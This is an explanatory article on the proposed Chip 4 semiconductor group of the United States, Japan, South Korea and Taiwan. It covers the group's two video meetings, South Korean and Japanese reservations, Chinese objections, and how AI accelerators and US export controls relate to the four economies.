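# The Chip 4 Alliance: the proposed semiconductor grouping of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

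## What the United States proposed, and the meetings of 2022 and 2023

The Chip 4, or Fab 4, was a semiconductor supply-chain group that the United States proposed to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The proposal became public in March 2022. Officials from the four held a preliminary video meeting in September 2022 and a second, hour-long one in February 2023, and nobody has reported a meeting since. The group never became a formal alliance, though newspapers usually called it one. Its official name was the US-East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience Working Group. Blanchard explained in *Taiwan says ‘Fab 4’ chip group held first senior officials meeting* that "fab" is industry shorthand for a fabrication plant, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers.

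The subject became urgent because, from the beginning of 2021, manufacturers around the world could not get enough chips and some carmakers had to halt production. Corrado, in *Clash or Consensus?*, mainly blamed companies for underestimating demand, but said the pandemic, natural disasters and shifting trade deals had made the shortage worse. He also raised the possibility that a hostile state could cause such damage deliberately if it controlled an irreplaceable step in production.

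### How a chip gets made, and who does what

Engineers first design a chip's circuit with specialised software (electronic design automation), filling in parts of it with reusable blocks licensed from other firms. The United States leads in both the software and the blocks. Many companies, called "fabless", only design chips and own no factories.

Turning a design into a chip requires specialised materials and machines. Japan is the leading supplier of the materials, especially the chemicals. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together control about 90 per cent of the capacity to make advanced chipmaking equipment, according to Corrado. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography tools that print the finest circuit patterns.

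Fabrication is the expensive part. A fab for 3-nanometre chips (a smaller number means a newer, denser generation) costs about $19 billion, and the investment loses its value in about five years, according to *Time for a ‘Semi-Quad’ Alliance*, an opinion article published in The Diplomat in May 2021. The article argued that only Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung could still afford to keep making the most advanced chips. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Samsung runs a foundry business and also makes its own chips. In the last quarter of 2022, TSMC took 58.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue and Samsung 15.8 per cent, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *The “Chip 4 Alliance” and Taiwan–South Korea Relations* (2023).

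Taiwan's strength is in logic chips, which process data, and in 2019 it made 92 per cent of those below 10 nanometres. South Korea's strength is in memory chips, which store data either temporarily while a device is using it (DRAM) or long term (NAND flash). Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, lead that market. After a wafer leaves the fab, workers cut it up, test the chips and seal them in packages. China leads the world in this last stage of production.

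How strong each economy looks depends a good deal on the measure used. The sales shares below come from Corrado. The production shares come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, as The Korea Times (2022) reported them in July.

| Economy | Share of world chip sales, 2020 | Share of world chip production, as reported in July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 10% |
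| South Korea | 20% | 19% |
| Japan | 10% | 13% |
| Taiwan | 7% | 21% |
| China | 5% | 24% |

Sales are counted under the home country of the company that sells the chip, and production under the place where the fab is. A chip designed by an American firm and made by TSMC in Taiwan therefore counts as an American sale and Taiwanese production. The four together had 84 per cent of sales, a figure that China-US Focus also gives for 2021, but only about 63 per cent of production, of which the American share was small. In 1990 the United States had made 37 per cent of the world's chips. Washington could hope that the four economies would have great influence if they acted together, and it was unlikely to secure its own supply without the other three.

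The group would cover nearly all the major areas of the chip value chain. Jo (2022), in *Preliminary ‘Chip 4’ meeting expected next week as China monitors*, wrote that it would cover all of them, but it did not include the Netherlands, where ASML is based. The four also did not lead in packaging, and according to Corrado, China produced most of the raw materials for chips, such as tungsten and silicon. A shortage of raw materials or packaging could therefore start outside the group.

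### Where the proposal came from

Accounts of the Chip 4 give different start dates, from 2020 to March 2022, mostly because some date the idea, others the government plan, and others the news of the plan.

The idea of a group of friendly chip producers predates the Chip 4 proposal. In September 2020, under the first Trump administration, officials from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and the European Union discussed bringing "like-minded" democracies together to shift supply chains away from mainland China, according to *US-China tech war* in the South China Morning Post. These talks were at most a forerunner of Chip 4, since they included the EU but not South Korea.

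The same four economies appear together in the "Semi-Quad" article of May 2021. President Biden had just held his first two in-person summits, with the leaders of Japan and South Korea, and had stressed chip supply after both. The article argued that separate deals with each country would not be enough. Subsidies might bring some fabs to the United States, but competitiveness depended on the cost of making each chip, which was lower in Asia. The technology was also spread across four economies that protected it unevenly, so China could acquire it through hiring, forced transfer or theft wherever protection was weakest. The article proposed a standing mechanism like the Quad (the security dialogue of the United States, Australia, Japan and India) or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and openly described its purpose as containment. It was an outsider's opinion piece and did not state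 US policy.

Government planning seems to have begun a few months later, in the second half of 2021, a date that fits three sources reasonably well. The Financial Times wrote on 12 September 2022, in *US struggles to mobilise its Asian 'Chip 4' alliance*, that the plans were first drawn up a year earlier. Tech Wire Asia's *Chip 4 Alliance* dates the initiative to late 2021. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Challenges and Opportunities for the “Chip 4” Group*, published soon after the first meeting, dates the earliest reports of US discussions to more than a year before that meeting.

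In March 2022 the news site BusinessKorea, citing one anonymous industry source, reported that Washington had proposed a chip alliance to its Asian partners and that Seoul did not find the idea fully acceptable. It gave no details of when or where the US had made the proposal, and neither government commented. The Diplomat (2022) later placed the first report in "early March" and credited it to the South China Morning Post. Late March is more likely, because that newspaper attributed its story to a Korean portal's report of the same week, and the Indian news agency ANI was passing on the BusinessKorea story on 29 March, in *US plans semiconductor alliance with Taiwan, South Korea, and Japan*.

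US officials probably drew up a plan for the Chip 4 in 2021 and had put it to at least South Korea by March 2022, when an industry source talked about it. Many later accounts say that President Biden proposed the grouping that month. They include the Global Taiwan Institute's 2023 article and Tech Wire Asia's *Is there really a Chip 4 Alliance?*, neither of which refers to a speech or a document.

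The name also took time to settle. In July 2022 Bae and Jo, in *US Asks South Korea for Response on Joining 'Chip 4 Alliance'*, gave the official American title as the "East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Network". By September it was the Working Group. South Korean officials avoided the word "alliance" and spoke of a "consultative body". According to Han, in *27th 'CHIP4' First Working-Level Meeting... Korea 'Uneasy' Amid Persistent Chinese Glare*, they also preferred "quadrilateral" to "four-country" because "four-country" would have implied that Taiwan was a country.

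### What the group was for

The Financial Times described the proposed group as a forum where governments and companies could discuss and coordinate policy on supply chain security, workforce development, research and development, and subsidies. Coordinating subsidies made sense because governments that each pay companies to build fabs can easily end up bidding against one another, and the United States was about to spend heavily under its CHIPS and Science Act. American officials presented this as a positive agenda, separate from the export controls and investment screening they were already using against China's chip industry.

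Most observers thought the plan was also meant to slow China down, and the first press reports, in March 2022, described it that way. Sujai Shivakumar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, told the Financial Times that the initiative was meant "partly to slow China's progress" and to give the United States time to rebuild its own industry. The Global Taiwan Institute's 2023 list of aims includes uniform export controls on China, protection of companies' intellectual property, a wider geographical spread of production, and "friend-shoring", which means moving supply to friendly countries. But South Korea's foreign minister, Park Jin, told lawmakers on 1 August 2022 that the group was meant to promote industry and did not aim to exclude China, as Yoo reported in *Park Jin, "The US Explains the Importance of the Chinese Market"*.

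The evidence for the second aim is mostly circumstantial. It rests on who was included and excluded, and on Washington's other actions at the time. The people who stated the aim openly were analysts and journalists. The inference is still fair, because China was the largest producer by location and bought about half of the chips sold in the world, so there would have been good reason to involve it in a forum concerned only with shortages. The two aims also overlap in practice. A fab built in Texas or Kumamoto instead of Wuxi makes the buyer's supply safer and leaves China with less of the industry, whatever the motive.

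Washington may well not have decided what the group would do. Corrado could not tell in 2022 whether it would share information, coordinate investment, diversify suppliers, align export controls, or do some mixture of these. The partners could not tell either. When Seoul agreed to attend a first meeting, its trade minister said the purpose would be to discuss what form the Chip 4 should take and how to run it.

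### Getting to a first meeting

In July 2022, the United States tried to speed up the process by telling South Korea that it planned a first working-level meeting for the end of August and wanted to know by then whether Seoul would attend. Japan and Taiwan had already responded positively. Washington had not agreed on the date with Seoul beforehand, and Lee's *Government Holds Closed Deputy Minister-Level Meeting to Discuss 'Chip4'* interpreted the request as a demand for a definite answer. South Korea's vice-ministers of foreign affairs, finance and trade were due to discuss the question behind closed doors on 19 July.

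On 8 August, before the deadline, the trade minister, Lee Chang-yang, announced that South Korea would take part in a preliminary meeting, as The Korea Daily reported in *Korea joining ‘Chip 4’ meeting despite Beijing’s opposition*. He expected it to take place in late August or early September. Seoul committed only to that meeting, largely because South Korean chipmakers sold so much to China and ran large plants there.

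The four governments did not meet in August. That month a Taiwanese official said that Taipei had not heard of any planned meeting, just after the South Korean foreign minister had told reporters that he expected to attend one, according to Asia Financial's *Taiwan Says It’s Yet to be Told of Asian Chipmakers Meeting*. The Financial Times found that by 12 September the four had still not arranged even preliminary talks. A US official nonetheless told the newspaper that Seoul had in effect decided to join, and admitted that going ahead without it would be difficult.

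### The preliminary meeting, September 2022

The four finally met by video at the end of September. Han dates the meeting to 27 September, "local time", but Taiwan's economics ministry, in Focus Taiwan's *Preliminary meeting on U.S.-proposed 'Chip 4' alliance held virtually* (2022), and South Korea's foreign ministry both gave Wednesday, which was the 28th. The time difference probably explains the discrepancy. In September, Seoul is 13 hours ahead of Washington and Taipei is 12, so a morning call in East Asia takes place the previous evening in Washington.

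The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), the de facto US embassy in Taipei, hosted the meeting, its spokesperson confirmed to Reuters (Wu, 2022). This was practical because none of the other three governments has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and each deals with it through an unofficial office of this kind. With AIT as host, officials could talk to their Taiwanese counterparts without a formal meeting of four states. South Korea sent its top representative in Taipei. Han describes the meeting as working-level and those attending as directors or senior officials.

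Little is public about what the participants said. The broad agenda covered how to strengthen the supply chain after two years of shortage and what the group might discuss in future. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said afterwards that the participants had exchanged views and that she hoped they could discuss how to work together on problems like the recent ones. The Global Taiwan Institute noted at the time that they had announced no formal agenda for the group and made no concrete plans for another meeting. Days later the United States, acting alone, introduced sweeping new controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

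### The video meeting of 16 February 2023

The next session was held four and a half months later. Taiwan's foreign ministry called it the first meeting of the group's senior officials and said it had taken many months of coordination. AIT again hosted it by video, and it lasted an hour.

The term "senior officials" needs qualification. The Taiwanese ministry did not say who had taken part, but South Korea's did. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-US-Japan-Taiwan 'Chip 4' Operation Begins in Earnest* reports that South Korea's chief representative was an official from its mission in Taipei, while the foreign and trade ministries in Seoul only observed, at director-general level. No minister or vice-minister appears in any account of the meeting. The participants were also slow to publicise it. A South Korean official described it to the press on 24 February, and Taiwan's foreign ministry confirmed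 it the next day in response to news reports.

The main subject was an early warning system through which the four governments would tell each other of coming shortages. The Taipei Times quoted an official at Taiwan's economics ministry as saying that the Taiwanese side wanted it to cover the whole supply chain, including raw materials and equipment. The American representatives talked about how well the four complemented each other, with Taiwan and South Korea strong in manufacturing, Japan in materials, and the United States in design and equipment.

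A Taiwanese official gave slightly more detail in Bloomberg's *US, Asian partners discussed supply chains in ‘Chip 4’ talks*. Each side would focus on what it knew best. Taiwan and South Korea would cover manufacturing, Japan would cover materials, and the United States would contribute as a major market, presumably with information about demand. Combining this information could in principle reveal a gap between upcoming orders and available capacity before it affected carmakers.

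It is not entirely clear who proposed the warning system. Bloomberg's source said Taiwan had proposed exchanging information as early as possible. *US-led semiconductor alliance setting up ‘early warning system’ to protect supply chains*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that Taiwan's economics ministry said the US side had suggested the system that month and the other three had responded positively. Both accounts can be true if Washington proposed the system and Taipei pressed for early and complete reporting within it.

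Neither export controls nor relations with China came up, even though Washington had by then reached an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of some advanced chipmaking machinery to China. Two members of the Chip 4 had thus gone outside the group to settle a major question about China's access to chip technology. The United States was probably keeping its word about separating the forum from its controls, and it probably also knew that the forum would not survive the subject.

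### What came out of them

The early warning system is the only concrete proposal known to have come out of the two meetings, and it was still at an early stage. The South China Morning Post wrote that the four "will set up" such a system, but the Taiwanese officials spoke only of a suggestion and positive responses. Nobody published a timetable, a list of the data each side would report, or a rule for when a government had to raise the alarm. The list and the rule matter a great deal because companies guard their order books and stock levels closely, and TSMC and Samsung are direct competitors. The task is also large. One analyst told the newspaper that chipmaking uses more than 100 materials from many sources.

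The meetings produced a partial idea for one of the four stated aims, supply security. Participants' accounts mention no workforce programme, joint research or understanding about subsidies. The original plan was for a forum of governments and companies, but no company took part in the February meeting. The South Korean trade minister had asked in August 2022 what form the group should take, but the question never received a public answer.

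The Asia Business Daily concluded in February 2023 that the group appeared to have officially started work. That conclusion was reasonable then but has not held up, since no report of a later meeting has surfaced in English, Korean or Chinese. The group may have met quietly since, as the February meeting stayed out of the news for a week, but regular warnings to four governments about chip shortages would be hard to keep out of the press for years. In September 2023 the Global Taiwan Institute still found full South Korean commitment "elusive". In March 2024, two years after the leak, Lee (2024), in *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply*, still called the group "proposed" and warned that it could become a chip cartel like OPEC.

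## The reservations of South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, and China's pressure

South Korea hesitated longest over the Chip 4, mainly because it had the most to lose in China. Newspapers in 2022 usually wrote that China took 60 per cent of its chip exports, a figure that includes Hong Kong, though The Korea Daily did not say so. Mainland China alone took 39.7 per cent in 2021, up from 3.2 per cent in 2000, according to Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry figures reported by the journalist Che. The higher figure is probably the better guide to South Korea's exposure, since many of the chips sent to Hong Kong go on to mainland factories. For memory chips, the country's speciality, Kim (2022), in *Why Beijing won't retaliate against Seoul for 'Chip 4'*, put China's share at 48 per cent of exports worth $70 billion.

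These buyers would have been hard to replace. China accounted for about 40 per cent of the world's IT production, according to the Financial Times, so phone and laptop brands in any country might well buy their Korean memory through Chinese assembly plants.

South Korea's two big chipmakers also produced in China. Samsung's complex in Xi'an, with two fabs and a packaging and testing plant, cost $25 billion and made more than 40 per cent of the company's NAND flash, the South China Morning Post reported. SK Hynix had a large DRAM fab in Wuxi. The Global Taiwan Institute estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM came from China, and Taiwan News put Wuxi's share alone at almost half. A company cannot move a fab and must keep installing newer equipment to keep it competitive. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, told the Financial Times that bringing new equipment into China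 had become difficult even before the United States proposed the group.

### The fear of sharing with rivals

A US official told the Financial Times that South Korea was also worried about the "competitive balance" between the large chip companies. The group might, for example, ask Samsung and TSMC to share technology with each other. Some South Koreans suspected that Washington would use the group to help two American competitors, Intel and Micron.

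Nobody is known to have proposed such sharing, but the group's stated aims included joint research, which would have raised the problem quickly. Tom's Hardware's *U.S.-Proposed Chip 4 Alliance Faces Opposition from Partners* noted another difficulty, that Samsung and SK Hynix might not be free to use their next manufacturing processes in their Chinese fabs if those processes were built on jointly developed technology.

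The Global Taiwan Institute found the same suspicion among the South Korean public, many of whom saw the group as a way to take advantage of their country's technology. It cited a poll in which 82.6 per cent said US semiconductor policy should consider the interests of South Korea and other allies. This is weak evidence about the Chip 4, since few people in any allied country would disagree with that.

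In September 2022 Kyung Kye-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip business, said that the company had taken its concerns to the government. He wanted Seoul to "seek understanding from China first and then negotiate with the US". But Seoul had already told Washington that it would attend the first meeting, and its foreign minister had flown to China two days later to explain.

### The case for joining

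South Korea's chipmakers sold to China but depended on American equipment and technology. In a report quoted by Lee, the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, a state think-tank, argued that neutrality would become hard to maintain. Washington could use its control of core technologies to influence production abroad, and in the worst case a country outside the group might be unable to make chips at all. This was speculative, as the United States had not made such a threat in connection with the Chip 4. But losing American equipment was a greater risk to Samsung and SK Hynix than losing Chinese customers. Without the customers they would have lost a large part of their revenue, but without the equipment they would eventually have been unable to make advanced chips anywhere, including in Xi'an and Wuxi.

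Park Jea-gun, an engineering professor at Hanyang University, thought Seoul should tell Beijing directly that US pressure left it no choice, and that unless South Korea joined, it could not make memory chips in China either. Yang Hyang-ja, a member of parliament and former Samsung executive, told the Chinese ambassador in September that joining was "not a matter of choice", according to Jo. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo argued more positively in late July that membership would make it easier to share information and cooperate with the other three, as Park and Jung (2022) reported in *S.Korea edges closer to joining US-led chip alliance*.

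Business opinion leaned the same way. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry surveyed 300 exporters and found that 53 per cent wanted South Korea to join, 41 per cent wanted it to hold off for now and only 5 per cent were opposed, even though exporters would have been among the first to suffer from a Chinese backlash, according to Reuters' *S.Korea to attend preliminary meeting of U.S.-led chipmaker group* (2022). The chamber announced the results nine days after the government had said it would attend the meeting. The respondents were exporters in general, so the survey is a poor guide to what chipmakers thought.

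### Seoul's decisions, July to September 2022

On 14 July, with Washington waiting for an answer, South Korea's presidential office said the government had no settled position. An official's comments in Bae's *Presidential Office "Discussing Semiconductor Cooperation Plans with the US through Various Channels"* show that the office expected people to see the group as a move against China, whatever its agenda. Six days later, the science minister urged caution because of the possible effects on other industries, Kan (2022) reported in *South Korea's ICT minister calls for caution on joining Chip 4*.

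The government then settled on calling the group a "consultative body", which it could defend in both capitals. Foreign Minister Park Jin used the term with foreign journalists in late July and promised to clear up any Chinese "misunderstanding" in person, according to *Will South Korea join US-led chip alliance 'Chip 4', and risk business*. The wording mattered because an alliance suggests common obligations, perhaps including restrictions on trade with China, while members of a consultative body can talk and then make their own decisions.

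Seoul gave Washington its answer by 7 August, a day before the trade minister's announcement. In *South Korea's Yoon plays down concerns over intention to join US-led chip*, Park reports that a presidential official said South Korea's decision on joining the group would depend on how the preliminary meeting went. Attending early was useful because the agenda was still open and South Korean officials wanted their position heard from the start.

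President Yoon Suk-yeol went somewhat further in September, when he told the New York Times that the Chip 4 was "necessary" for close communication among the four, but his government's formal commitment did not change. The US official who said Seoul had in effect decided to join was probably right about its intentions, though Seoul had kept the option of leaving after one meeting.

### What China objected to

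Chinese officials objected to the group mostly on free-trade grounds. Asked on 19 July about the American deadline for Seoul, foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian accused the United States of "coercive diplomacy", of forcing industries to relocate and of splitting the world market. He urged "relevant parties" to consider their long-term interests (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 19, 2022*, 2022). A week later he made the same appeal to South Korea by name (Global Times, *China urges S. Korea to care for global industrial and supply chain*, 2022).

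The commerce ministry's warning, also in July, was milder. Its spokesperson, Shu Jueting, said the Chip 4 should help to stabilise supply chains and that no such framework should discriminate against or exclude others, according to the Reuters journalists Xu, Qiu and Woo. Her statement left room for a group that was open to others. The Global Times reported a similar point from China's ambassador in Seoul, Xing Haiming, who told a South Korean television channel that the important chip economies were "Chip5", with China as the fifth.

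Taiwan's membership hardly featured in these statements. At the 19 July press conference, Zhao did not mention Taiwan in his answer on the Chip 4. He answered several other questions about Taiwan in much harsher terms, threatening "strong and resolute measures" if Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, went there.

### The Qingdao talks

Park Jin met China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Qingdao on 9 August, the day after Seoul's announcement and a week after Pelosi had visited Taiwan. Wang asked both countries to commit themselves to five things, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi* (2022) lists:

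- independence, free from external interference
- good neighbourly relations, with regard for each other's major concerns
- openness and stable, unimpeded supply chains
- equality and non-interference in each other's internal affairs
- multilateralism and the principles of the UN Charter

The Asan Forum's *Country Report* (2022), a review of the South Korean press, interpreted the list as a thinly veiled demand that Seoul stay out of the Chip 4 and deploy no more American missile defences. That is a reasonable reading of the points about interference and supply chains, though Wang's wording did not commit China to any response if Seoul went ahead.

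Park replied that South Korea was attending the meeting purely in its own interest and was not targeting any country. He suggested it could even serve as a "bridge" for China, according to The Korea Daily's *Park tries to assuage Wang on chips in Qingdao* (2022). A South Korean official said Wang had listened closely and expected Seoul to keep making sound judgements.

China and South Korea published different accounts of what they had agreed. *China and ROK Agree to Jointly Keep Industrial and Supply Chains Stable* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says both sides accepted the principles of "non-discrimination, non-exclusion, openness and transparency", which are close to the commerce ministry's conditions for the Chip 4. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported only that they had agreed to talk more about managing supply chains. Neither account names the Chip 4.

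China's tone seemed to soften a little afterwards. Yang, who met Ambassador Xing in July and again on 20 September, thought he had become less intent on opposing the group and more interested in where it was heading, though he still told her he was concerned about South Korea joining.

### The THAAD precedent

South Koreans took even mild warnings seriously because China had punished their businesses a few years earlier over THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American missile-defence system. Seoul agreed to host the system in 2016 for protection from North Korea, and it arrived the next year, but Beijing called it an American scheme to spy on China. The Korea Times recalled in August 2022 that the retail group Lotte had to give up its long-established operations in China and that South Korean games companies could not get licences to sell new titles there.

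The dispute was still open during the Chip 4 talks. In 2017 the previous South Korean government stated "three noes": it would not accept more THAAD units, join a US missile-defence network or enter a military alliance with the United States and Japan. Park told Wang in Qingdao that the policy had never been an agreement or a promise. The next day China's foreign ministry publicly reminded Seoul of the policy and added "one restriction", on the use of the THAAD units already in place. The ministry published the exchange in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022* (2022).

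Kim argued that chips would be different. China had imported $350 billion worth in 2021, about 13 per cent of its total imports. Its own chipmakers were well behind, and US sanctions were making it harder for them to catch up. Beijing could do without Lotte's shops much more easily than without Samsung's memory chips. Kim's sources were South Korean officials and analysts, some of whom had an interest in calming the public, but their forecast seems to have been correct.

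### Did China retaliate?

Nobody has identified a Chinese measure that punished South Korea, Japan or Taiwan for taking part in the Chip 4. The main claim to the contrary comes from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, which wrote that South Korea's decision had significantly strained economic relations and that South Korean chip exports to China fell for 15 months in a row after August 2022.

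A quiet instruction to Chinese buyers is possible and would fit the timing, but it probably does not explain the fall in exports, because the market for memory chips was already turning down. According to Kim, South Korean chip inventories in May 2022 were 53.4 per cent higher than a year before, which suggests that demand was weakening well before Seoul announced anything. Chip exports to all countries fell by 7.8 per cent in August, the first decline in 26 months. Choi, in *6 out of 10 Experts Say "Semiconductor Industry Crisis... Will Continue"*, attributed the industry's troubles to oversupply, falling demand and growing inventories. Brookings blamed the chipmakers' losses that year largely on China's economic slump under its COVID-19 lockdowns.

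China also responded to measures the United States took on its own, and some later accounts mix these responses with its objections to the Chip 4. In December 2022 it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization against the new US chip rules, as Fortune (2022) reported. It imposed sanctions on Micron in 2023 and, that July, announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. China's Ministry of Commerce described the metal controls as normal international practice, though many observers saw them as a response to US policy.

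The Micron case is good evidence that Beijing was not punishing South Korea, because Beijing was objecting that Samsung and SK Hynix might sell China too little. In April 2023, two months after the Chip 4's last known meeting, Washington reportedly wanted South Korean chipmakers not to fill the gap if Micron lost sales in China. China's commerce ministry called this "textbook bullying", according to China Daily (2023).

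### Taiwan's seat

Taiwan had a reason to join that the others lacked, because most international bodies exclude it and its dealings with other governments on technology were mainly bilateral. Washington had also left it out of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, launched that May to discuss supply chains and other matters with regional partners. Regular Chip 4 meetings would have given Taiwanese officials a seat alongside those of three other governments, which the Global Taiwan Institute called a key step. The meetings would also have given Taipei a regular channel to Seoul, after distant relations since South Korea switched recognition to Beijing in 1992.

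President Tsai Ing-wen told visiting US lawmakers in September 2022 that producing chips in democratic countries was critical to sustainable supply chains. With this "democracy chips" argument, she presented Taiwan's share of advanced manufacturing as a reason for other democracies to include and protect it. The argument also suited the proposed group, since all four members were democracies and China was not included.

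Taiwan's trade with China, however, gave it a reason for caution. China was its largest trading partner, machinery and integrated circuits made up a large part of its exports, and senior Taiwanese officials admitted that a complete separation in advanced technology would be extremely difficult. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former US economic security official, told the Financial Times that Taiwan's chipmakers also bought many of their raw materials from China. She thought it "absurd" to expect Taiwan and South Korea to move in lockstep with Washington. Taipei could support a forum on shortages with little harm to its economy, but common restrictions on China would have done much more damage.

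Taiwan's presence was itself a problem for South Korea and Japan. Each has its own one-China policy, under which it recognises Beijing and has only unofficial ties with Taipei. Beijing's "one-China principle" is stricter and treats Taiwan as part of China. South Korean or Japanese officials could therefore discuss chips with Taiwanese officials without, in their view, breaking their own policies, but Beijing could still call the meeting a violation.

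A senior South Korean official told the Financial Times that Seoul had asked the United States for assurances that Beijing could not interpret Taiwan's involvement as such a challenge. Washington could hardly guarantee Beijing's interpretation, and whether it gave a formal answer is not public. It could, however, offer an unofficial setting, with the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) as host. This lowered the risk for Seoul, but Taipei took part without the diplomatic status that would have made its participation most valuable.

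### Japan's business interests and its dispute with Seoul

Japan was more willing than South Korea, but it wanted limits. Its economic security minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported working with the United States on supply chains while warning that security measures should not restrict business or damage innovation and efficiency. Japanese toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon had a lot at stake because they sold large amounts of equipment to China.

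Tokyo also had less need of a new forum because it had already agreed principles for chip cooperation with Washington on 4 May 2022. The principles, set out in *半導体協力基本原則* (2022) from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), begin with open markets, transparency and free trade. They then cover manufacturing capacity, workforce development, emergency coordination in a shortage and joint research, which is most of what the Chip 4 was supposed to discuss. The text also refers to like-minded "countries and regions", a wording that can include Taiwan without calling it a country.

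Japan's worst problem within the group was with South Korea. In 2019, during a dispute over Japan's wartime use of Korean labour, Japan tightened export controls on chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The controls were still in force when the United States asked the two countries to protect each other's supply. South Korea's trade minister hoped the Chip 4 would help ease the controls, but a Japanese official told the Financial Times that the unresolved tensions could limit what the group did if South Korea joined.

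Japan and South Korea settled the dispute between themselves. Japan lifted its export controls in March 2023, when Yoon visited Tokyo to repair relations. The visit drew a strong public backlash in South Korea. The Chip 4 had held its last known meeting by then.

Japan's own chip revival did not depend on the group either. METI had warned in June 2021 that the country's share of world production could fall from 10 per cent to as little as zero by 2030, according to the Hoover Institution. Its main worry was American industrial policy, which might draw Japan's valuable materials suppliers across the Pacific. Tokyo responded with subsidies of its own, most visibly for two projects:

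- **Kumamoto.** TSMC, with Sony, Denso and Toyota as minority partners, has been making chips for image sensors and cars there since December 2024, using older processes of 12 to 28 nanometres. A second fab is under construction, and TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production in 2028. The government intends to give the two fabs up to 1.2 trillion yen ($7.7 billion), according to Lee (2026), in *US, Japan emerge as Korean chipmakers' production bases amid AI boom*.
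- **Rapidus.** Eight Japanese companies founded this chipmaker in August 2022 to produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido, using technology developed with IBM. It showed its first prototypes in July 2025 and received another 631.5 billion yen from the government in April 2026. It expects to begin mass production in late 2027, so it has yet to show that it can make such chips in volume.

South Korean companies may now work with Japanese chipmakers. In September 2026 Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, told a Japanese newspaper that joint production with the Japanese memory maker Kioxia was "one option". Tom's Hardware had doubted in 2022, when the Chip 4 was under discussion, that Kioxia would want to develop even basic technology with its South Korean rivals.

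## AI chips and export controls: what was decided outside the group

The shortage that brought the four governments together in September 2022 had mostly hurt makers of cars and electronics. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and demand for AI accelerators, the logic chips that train and run AI models, then surged. Most of the work of making these chips is done in the four members' territories. But the rules on who may buy the chips, and who may own the machines that make them, came from the United States acting alone or from its talks with one or two governments at a time.

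### How the four economies make an AI accelerator

Nvidia's newest accelerator is the Rubin GPU. The company sells it mainly in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of these GPUs, and announced in November 2026 that the rack had shipped.

Nvidia's engineers in California design the Rubin GPU, largely with software from two other American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC then makes the chip in Taiwan on its 3-nanometre process. Each GPU has two pieces of silicon, called dies, with 336 billion transistors between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

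To make a die, TSMC coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, projects part of the circuit pattern onto it, and etches or deposits material where the pattern allows. It repeats this for dozens of layers. Japanese companies such as Shin-Etsu lead the world in wafers and photoresist, and Japan's Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that apply the resist. Many of the etching and deposition tools come from two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. Chipmakers do not publish a full list of each chip's suppliers, so outsiders cannot be sure whose products go into a Rubin chip, but there are few alternatives to these firms.

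The GPU also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of DRAM dies stacked on top of each other. The GPU calculates faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so the stacks sit right beside it. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks of the latest type, HBM4 (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make such memory in large volumes. SK Hynix buys the control die at the bottom of its HBM4 stacks from TSMC.

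TSMC then mounts the two GPU dies and the eight stacks on a shared base that connects them. This step, called advanced packaging, is much harder than the ordinary packaging in which China leads. Nvidia ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. If all of them were NVL72s, 박 calculates, they would need 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks of HBM4 every month. In July 2026, Nvidia secured part of its supply through a long-term HBM4 agreement with SK Hynix's parent group (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Secures SK Hynix HBM Memory In $500B AI Infrastructure Deal*).

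Printing the finest layers is the one major step that the four do not cover, because TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States has some influence over ASML, partly because an American subsidiary in San Diego builds the machines' light source, but the Dutch government licenses their export. The four could therefore have shared information about almost every input to an AI accelerator, but without the Dutch government they could not have guaranteed the supply of the most important machine or kept it from China.

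### The controls of 7 October 2022

Nine days after the preliminary meeting, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new export controls on China. BIS said that China was using advanced chips to modernise its military, including its nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and to abuse human rights. The rules restricted finished chips, the equipment for making them, and the work of American citizens and residents.

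A chip needed a licence if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100, the standard accelerator of the time, performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992, and its data rate was exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia reduced the data rate to 400 and sold the slower version to China as the A800. BIS stopped these sales in October 2023 by dropping the data rate threshold.

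The equipment rule required a licence for sending American tools to any fab in China that made one of the following:

- logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, with the three-dimensional transistors used at that level
- DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash with 128 or more layers of memory cells

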